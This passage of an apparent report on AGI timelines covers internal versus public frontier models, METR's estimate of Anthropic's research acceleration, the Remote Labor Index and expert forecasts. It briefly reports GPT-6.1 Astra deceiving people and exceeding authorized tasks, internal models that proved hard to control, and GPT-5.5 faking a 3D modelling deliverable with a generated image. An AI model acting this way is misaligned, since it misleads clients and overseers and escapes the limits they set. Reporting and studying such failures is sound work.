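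Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of a company avoiding this pressure. Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and their founding statement described "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They argued that a company without product cycles could concentrate on research and protect its safety work from short-term commercial demands. Investors had given it about $3 billion by the spring of 2025, so it could operate without customers for some time.

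If the plan works as first described, people outside the company will have no earlier products to extrapolate from. The company also gives up the chance to learn from users the way OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

Sutskever has become less committed to the straight-shot plan. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said it might change because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because there is value in people seeing powerful AI at work in the world. He added that even a straight shot would involve releasing the system gradually. This is close to OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment, though Sutskever's first product would be much more capable.

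### A proof from a model that nobody could buy

The clearest evidence of a gap between internal and public models came in the week of Astra's launch. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal system with proving that the equations for a moving fluid can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that a smooth flow can break down. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. In *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Mills (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

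OpenAI began the effort on September 1, after its researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous math questions that each carry a $1 million prize. It put roughly 10,000 agents to work on the problems that were still open. They finished the Navier–Stokes proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and Astra then took 17 hours to put it in a form a computer could check. A stronger model was already working on the proof when customers got Astra on September 3.

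It is much harder to say how much stronger the model was, because OpenAI also used so much computing power. Willison (2026), quoting the announcement, reports that the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. At Astra's public price for output, the first figure comes to $6.5 million and the second to $15 million. Few customers would spend $6.5 million on a single question. To separate the effect of the better model from that of the computing power, somebody would have to give Astra the same problem and the same 130 billion tokens.

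Public models had already helped with similar work. The New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol. They had a breakthrough on August 15, and the rumors that reached OpenAI were about them. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI benefited from their work. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see it and the proofs differ significantly, but it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The internal model's advantage in this case may have been mainly speed, but that would still be a large advantage, since it took days and the two experts with older public models took most of a year.

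### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

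*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) says people had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. The same ability makes deception and unauthorized actions more dangerous, so the models a company most wants to sell may also be the most likely to fail its safety tests. Customers went straight from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so they got whatever progress OpenAI had made between the two all at once.

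Axios (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the article, both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and tests had shown these internal models were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would end public releases of the most powerful models. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

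### What outsiders can infer about the gap

Outsiders can be confident that the gap exists, since OpenAI has described a stronger internal model and published what it produced, but they can't measure the gap well. Phrases like "significantly more capable" and "far more powerful" don't show how large it is, and employees who worry about a model may know its worst test results better than its average ones. The tests that Kinniment and colleagues published in November covered only public models.

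If AI progress speeds up, the same release delay also leaves the public further behind in ability, even if companies become no more secretive. Suppose a company's products are always four months behind its best internal model. At the recent rate of about 18 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public is about 6 points behind. If progress becomes twice as fast and the delay stays the same, the public is about 12 points behind, three quarters of the distance from GPT-5 to Astra.

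Companies can also get better results from the same model by using more computing power. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says they run their models with something like 10,000 times as much as ordinary users. The figure is a rough estimate, but the Navier–Stokes effort makes it believable. A customer who tried the internal model in a chat window might find it only a little better than Astra.

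### How METR estimated Anthropic's pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the best outside look at progress within a company, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, and their work on the assessment was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

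The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before:

| What METR estimated | Pace compared with before | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to do the analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | – |
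| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 would be no surprise |

Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one year, 1.9 times the old pace. The lower figure for all developers might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others, in which case the index understates how good they are. METR could not tell which explanation was right.

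The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, a limit omitted from headlines such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR was uncertain how closely these scores track real-world usefulness, and scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are approaching the maximum.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling in speed on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). Lifland and colleagues use the same figure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. The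 report led them to bring forward their forecasts for AI-run research.

### The evidence METR had to leave out

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the subjects of the missing evidence, which include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

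The reasons for the 80 percent figure were redacted, so readers cannot check it. Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it could make in public. That may be true of the overall conclusion, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to read it.

METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

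In one case, readers can compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It considered a higher figure plausible, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader in August could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3.

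The number 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must be plausibly due to AI. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

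### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra points out that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and training runs keep growing at their old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

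In the simple model that Cotra uses, algorithmic progress depends equally on labor and on the computing power for experiments:

$$\text{algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

With the same amount of compute for experiments, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labor. Because METR's estimate is uncertain, Cotra considers a speedup of two to three times, which takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so this labor factor has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that the factor today is ten, meaning each researcher would get ten days of work done every day. A company would gain less by giving each researcher nine assistants.

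Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speedup of about twelve times, which is close. But people are poor judges of their own productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned an earlier figure and called for a third party to interview staff instead, as METR later did. In May, METR (2026) had objected to another Anthropic survey because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

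Code output gives a lower bound on the productivity gain without relying on opinions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa (2026) notes that others at METR disagree. The assumption about the code is doubtful, since a model can easily write 200 lines where a person would write 50.

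The November estimate is evidence against Todd's earlier view that AI was probably not speeding up progress much. It doesn't refute that view, because the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, would be a modest effect.

### AI that chooses the experiments

Much of a researcher's value lies in "research taste", the judgment about which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this judgment on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each participant, a person or a model, designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so programming skill could not make up for poor judgment.

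Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited human experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they would have matched the best experts around June 2026 and passed them without a noticeable jump. This also bears on the argument that a shortage of chips will hold back AI-run research, because better choices produce more research from the same chips.

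Eight tasks are few, however, and tasks with measurable efficiency have clearer goals than much of real research. Anthropic tested taste differently, with a benchmark called TASTE in which a model picks the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 percent at its highest effort, where guessing would score 50. With only 92 pairs, that score has a margin of error of about ten points, so it might be little better than chance. The two results are compatible, because a model does well on TasteVal if its experiments work and on TASTE if it agrees with experts before anyone has tried the idea. When a model disagrees with the experts, either could be wrong.

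### A hidden leap or hidden steps

These findings could support one version of the view that AGI will arrive suddenly, in which a company develops it internally and outsiders learn of it months later. OpenAI reported a "step change" in its internal model's performance, and the model then solved a problem that had been open for generations. If a company kept such a system unreleased for nine months while progress ran at twice its old speed, the public would fall behind by what used to be a year and a half of progress, and a release at that point would look like a sudden jump.

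Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue, as Mowshowitz notes, that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. With the internal models included, a steeper climb fits the data better, and the estimated speedup rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. Progress then looks faster but also smoother, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the company were hiding a single breakthrough.

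The way research gets done could change abruptly even if models' scores rise smoothly. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers had seen "signs of life". As long as those parts require people, people limit the speed of everything else. A model only slightly better than the last one could suddenly remove that limit, and this would happen first inside a company. On the evidence so far, internal models more likely improve in modest steps, but that doesn't guarantee that the pace of research will change gradually.

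A large company also probably couldn't keep AGI secret for long. Buckmaster and Alpöge had their breakthrough on August 15, and by September 1 a garbled version of the news had reached OpenAI, a direct competitor of Alpöge's employer. The Wall Street Journal learned why OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1, and Axios learned what employees thought of models that no customer had used. Outsiders would probably learn from rumors like these that something had happened, but not whether the system met anyone's definition of AGI. A small company with no customers, such as Safe Superintelligence, would be less likely to leak even that much.

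## Effects on work and the economy after release

Researchers disagree about how soon the use of newly released models at work will change the economy. In May 2025, while commentators were arguing over whether OpenAI's o3 was AGI, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that the answer made no practical difference. In *AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they argue that AI's effects do not become sudden at any threshold of ability.

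Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because nobody could overlook an explosion, and because the bomb soon helped end a war and then reshaped world politics. They expect AGI to be hard to recognize and to have no immediate impact.

### Ability, diffusion and declarations

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between what an AI system can do and what it changes. An AI might know more than any medical researcher, but it could not do the whole job unless society let it run large experiments on people, which they say should not and will not happen. They see similar limits in almost every job. They therefore treat OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to most economically valuable work, as a description of the world rather than of a system. Morris and colleagues made the same distinction and recommended judging a system by what it could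 do. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can determine this in a laboratory, because no test reproduces the messy conditions of a real workplace.

After release, AI's effects depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread. Companies have to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganize, and governments have to adapt their laws. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 percent, but it was remarkable for how long it lasted. At 3 percent a year, an economy more than quadruples in fifty years, even if no single year is dramatic. Narayanan and Kapoor call people "a moving target" because, as machines make some tasks cheap, workers move to others that machines can't yet do.

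If both points are right, a declaration of AGI gives nobody a reason to act. It doesn't help a hospital decide which tasks to hand over to AI or a government decide which laws to change. Astra's launch mostly supports this. OpenAI restricted the model because of its hacking skills, not because Brockman thought it might be AGI, and Microsoft and OpenAI had already removed the term from their contract.

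Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about AI's effects, so neither a sudden laboratory breakthrough nor an impressive model would refute it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns that people who came to accept their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the historical comparison, which is imperfect. Electricity needed new wires and machines, while AI reaches offices through computers they already own. ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months, but trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a company around one. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, although the task is trivial for a person. By September 2026 Astra's launch video showed it booking a tennis court, but Altman was still scrolling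 through his inbox himself.

They have since become more explicit about AI's potential. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove these limits and with those who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them.

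Kapoor and colleagues give new medicines as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. The researchers want to ask next whether testing can become faster too, for instance through computer simulation. The question is sensible, but it makes the estimate of "decades" less secure. If institutions can reform, the length of the delay is partly a political choice, and the history of electricity is a weaker guide to it.

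### Replacing whole workers and automating research

Many delays come from fitting a new tool into work that people still do, but an AI that could replace a remote worker outright might avoid them. A company that already sends instructions and files to online freelancers could send them to an AI instead, without retraining anyone. New companies could also start with AI workers and undercut slower rivals. Adoption would then depend mainly on the quality and price of the AI's work, and a single release could change both.

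The generality of AGI weakens the claim that displaced workers can keep moving to new tasks. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Remote Labor Index* that electronic calculators replaced people who did calculations for a living but could not do the jobs those people took next. An AI that could do all of today's remote work would probably have many of the same general skills as people, so it could take over new jobs as they appeared.

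Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that companies will be able to use AI agents as drop-in replacements for workers without careful testing and integration. Their skepticism is convincing for long-term employees, who know their colleagues, remember last year's decisions and answer for their mistakes, but less so for freelancers hired for one project by a client they have never met.

AI research might avoid the delay as well, because the companies that build the models are also their first users. OpenAI's agents can now complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They still fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks that involve inference (running trained models), and OpenAI says that people remain central to the work. Some of its researchers use coding agents heavily, running up to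 $23,000 worth of computing a day through them.

Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2025 that AI might improve itself without limit and that this could cause some sudden effects. They recommended early warning systems for such self-improvement, since a system could be AGI without being capable of it, or capable of it without being AGI. In 2026 Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. The researchers see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones.

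Faster research doesn't by itself speed up diffusion. If AI companies made ten years of progress in one, a drug regulator would still need as long as before to approve a trial. But a much better model might need less supervision and less adjustment to each workplace, which would remove some of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika and colleagues created the Remote Labor Index to measure how much freelance work AI can already do from start to finish. They began with 64 categories of work on the freelancing site Upwork and excluded 21 that did not suit a standardized test, such as local photography, which requires somebody to be there, and improving a website's search ranking, which takes too long to show results. They then paid experienced freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After removing unsuitable projects and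 adding some from other sources, they had 240 projects in 23 categories.

Each project consists of a description of the job, the files needed to do it and the version a professional produced. The work includes architecture, product design, animation and computer games. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the whole set was worth about $144,000. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that AI companies can't train on them.

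Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI did at least as well as the professional, so a nearly finished project does not count. In 2025, agents delivered corrupted files, drawings made of childish shapes and, in one case, an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one.

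The judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that they judged reliably, because almost every project failed. Two judges who each approved 3 percent of projects at random would agree about 94 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex.

Because human judges are expensive, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tested an AI judge. The AI judge ranked models in roughly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, while human judges gave it 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modeled in 3D, and a judge had to open the 3D model to catch this. Companies that buy AI work also need someone who can tell whether it is good.

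### From 2.5 to 41.3 percent

| Results published | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures are from the benchmark table released with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Part of the earlier rise probably came from more favorable test conditions. By July the Center for AI Safety was giving each model up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also had a second agent criticize the work so that the first could revise it.

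The step from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 took two months, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026). The odds of success had been doubling about every three and a half months since October 2025, and at that pace the step would have taken almost six months. By AI Impacts' measure, Fable 5.2 was therefore three or four months early. That is a large jump for one release, but far smaller than the jumps of a hundred years or more in other technologies.

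Most customers may not notice a large gain in AI capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers Fable 5.2's gain on the index large and important but finds the model no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. The difference appears on long or difficult jobs, which many people never give to an AI.

The time a job takes a person also does not predict very well whether an AI model can do it. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse, and perhaps slightly better, on projects that had taken people longer. Models made some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. METR's time horizon, which depends on longer tasks being harder, works for programming but not for this wider range of work. A model with a week-long time horizon in programming may therefore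 fail at a task in another field that takes a person an afternoon.

### What the score means for a definition based on paid work

If "most economically valuable work" means more than half, Fable 5.2 is about nine points short on this sample, and its successor could pass. But even a score of 51 percent would not show that a model met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. The index leaves out all physical work, and also tutoring, project management and other work with clients or colleagues. It also counts a tie with the professional as a success, whereas the charter requires AI to outperform people.

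The index measures the share of projects completed, regardless of their value. In October 2025 Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects but earned only 1.2 percent of their total value, because it succeeded at the cheaper ones. So a model could complete most of the projects while people still did most of the valuable work. On the other hand, each project is judged against a professional's version, so that professional scores 100 percent by definition. Another freelancer of equal skill would sometimes do worse than that version, so parity with people must be somewhere below 100 percent.

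Cost could make adoption sudden even if ability improves smoothly. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If a client paid that for every attempt and could use only the successes, each usable result would cost about $950 at a success rate of 15.8 percent and about $360 at 41.3 percent. Professionals charged $633 on average, so the AI would go from costing more than a professional to costing less. The break-even success rate at that price is 24 percent. For the projects Manus completed, professionals charged an average of $287, which raises the break-even rate to 52 percent. Clients would also have to pay for checking the work. Human judges needed only 11 minutes per project on average, but they had a professional's version for comparison.

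Models did better on a test that gave partial credit. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the kind of work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65 percent. If a model does only two thirds of an assignment, a person still has to find out what is missing and finish it.

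Hong and colleagues also explain why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's economic impact. Many tests compare new models with older ones instead of with people, include only tasks that are easy to grade, and become targets for training. The Remote Labor Index largely avoids the first two problems, so rising scores on it are better evidence about work than record scores on most benchmarks. But it measures what AI could do for clients, and economic data are needed to determine whether clients are using AI.

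### From more code to more software

If a software company orders its developers to double their output with AI, they may submit twice as many code changes within a year while the company's products improve much less, because developers who know the target can reach it by splitting each change into two. The increase therefore may not support the argument that AI will have sudden effects because determined managers can make people adopt it quickly.

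Even a real increase in code may do little to improve the finished product. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day, but METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

Work that AI can't do limits software releases just as it limits AI research. If writing code is 40 percent of the work behind a release and becomes four times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, releases become only about 1.4 times as frequent. The other work includes deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of delay. But if a later model could do that work too, the limit would disappear, and releases could increase abruptly after years of modest gains.

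### Productivity and white-collar hiring

Output per hour in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year over the long run. AI could be important even if growth stayed at that pace for another year. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even the internet barely affected GDP.

Ordinary growth like this would occur under slow diffusion, but also just before a sudden change. National averages also hide large changes in small industries. If an industry that makes up 4 percent of the economy doubled its output per hour in four years, it would add only about three quarters of a percentage point to annual national productivity growth, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

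Employment figures can be just as ambiguous. Suppose a country loses 720,000 white-collar jobs over three years through unfilled vacancies rather than layoffs, while the rest of its economy keeps hiring.

That is 20,000 jobs a month, which looks gradual. Employers who use a little more AI each year can leave vacancies unfilled without dismissing anyone. But cautious employers would also start with a hiring freeze if they expected AI to replace whole jobs soon. AI would be unlikely to explain all of a decline that began in 2023, because as late as October 2025 the best agent could complete only one freelance project in forty. Economists would also have to estimate how many jobs there would have been without AI.

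### What a sudden break would look like

If AI began to replace workers outright, the same measures should change together and within a few quarters:

| Measure | What gradual change might look like | What a sudden break might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Above 90% only after many more releases | Above 90% after one or two releases, at a small fraction of a freelancer's price |
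| Software | Much more code, but only slightly more releases | Releases and downloads rise as fast as the amount of code |
| US output per hour | Growth of about 2% a year | Growth of 6% or more for several quarters, including in industries that don't make AI |
| White-collar employment | A loss of 20,000 jobs a month, through unfilled vacancies | Three years of such losses within one quarter, through layoffs, with few of those workers finding new office jobs |

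Most of these figures are illustrative. Even 6 percent growth would be far below the 19 percent a year needed to double output in four years, as in Christiano's test. Any one of these changes could have another cause. Companies also lay off office workers in a recession, for example, but output falls too. If employment dropped while output kept growing quickly, replacement by AI would be a much better explanation than a recession.

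An abrupt change in the economy would appear in official data only after a delay, because statistical agencies publish quarterly figures weeks after the quarter ends and then revise them. The timing of the change would not necessarily show when AGI arrived. If a country began to accept tax returns and building plans signed by an AI that had been on sale for three years, accountants and architects could lose much of their work within months, even if no new model had been released.

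## When surveys, forecasting platforms and models expect AGI

Economic data can show only what AI has already changed. To estimate when AGI will arrive, people have surveyed AI researchers, combined the predictions of online forecasters and built models of AI progress. Their estimates range from 2027 to 2116, and part of that spread comes from how they worded the questions.

### Two questions and a gap of 69 years

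The latest date comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The respondents had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time.

Some of the researchers were asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Both standards are much higher than most definitions of AGI, because they include physical work and require machines to beat people at everything.

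| Year by which researchers saw a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

In all three surveys, the forecast dates for machines doing every occupation were more than sixty years later than those for machines doing every task. These answers are inconsistent, since occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The surveys randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so the gap can't come from asking a more cautious group about occupations.

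Small differences between the questions may have affected the answers. Only the task version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation version first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then asked each person to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may well make people more cautious. In a 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace and colleagues also suggested that people might have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or might have predicted adoption despite the instructions, but they did not know which explanation was right.

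The researchers most often named jobs in computing or mathematics as among the last they expected to be automated. Three years later, these are among the fields where AI has advanced most.

The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Half the researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance, and the other half gave the chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. On the task question, answers in the first format implied a 50 percent chance within 17 years, while those in the second implied 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two, though the format researchers happened to get can hardly have affected their views of AI.

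*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that turning the answers into one date takes further choices. Each person gave only three points, so the analysts fitted a curve through them and then averaged everyone's curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90, 20 and 10 percent. The average is 40 percent, but the median is 20. The shape of the fitted curves matters most for distant dates such as 2116, which was 93 years away, beyond the 50 years that half the researchers were usually considering.

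A cruder calculation supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their field had come since they started working in it. Extrapolating that pace gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years from the task question.

### What happened to the survey's other predictions

The survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, and a few of those forecasts can already be checked. In 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers gave a later date, about 2054. OpenAI's internal model proved the Navier–Stokes result in September 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) records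 that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models on November 20. The forecasts were about a quarter of a century too late, on a question in or near the researchers' own field.

However, researchers have sometimes been too optimistic, or at least have come to think so. By 2023, they had given later dates to 15 of the 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey. An error on mathematics therefore doesn't justify making every other date 25 years earlier, least of all for jobs such as wiring a house.

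### A newer panel with a median of 2050

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of its April and May 2026 round. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as a person doing the same work.

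The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, experts expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047. Headlines that give 2050 as the date for AGI omit that condition. An overall chance of 50 percent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional chances were 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different answers.

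This panel and the 2023 survey also give dates for different events. Grace and colleagues asked what would be feasible. In their questions about narrower tasks, that meant a top laboratory could build it within a year if it chose to. The panel's definition requires a product that people can buy and agreement about it among a majority of experts. A system that a company kept for internal use could therefore count for the survey but not for the panel.

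When the survey began, METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. This faster progress than the panel expected is some reason to think 2050 is too late. But the panel's definition covers every non-physical occupation, and an expert could have expected rapid progress in software and still doubted that it would soon extend to teaching or management.

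### Metaculus and an Atari game from 1984

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, members give probabilities instead of placing bets, and the site combines them. One of its questions, open since January 2020, asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Unlike the announcement markets on Polymarket and Kalshi, it requires a system to pass tests, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarizes. In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote on X that AI had met all but one:

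| Requirement | Model that met it, according to Mollick |
|---|---|
| Pass a typed Turing test as hard as the one for the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 |
| Score at least 90% on questions that need everyday knowledge, such as working out what a pronoun refers to | GPT-3 |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from pictures of the exam pages | GPT-4 |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | None |

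The game is hard for a program that learns from its score, because a player has to make many correct moves before earning any points. The table also shows another obstacle, which is that Mollick credits three different models while Metaculus requires one unified system. That system should, for instance, be able to explain its reasoning on a mathematics problem or say what it is doing in the game.

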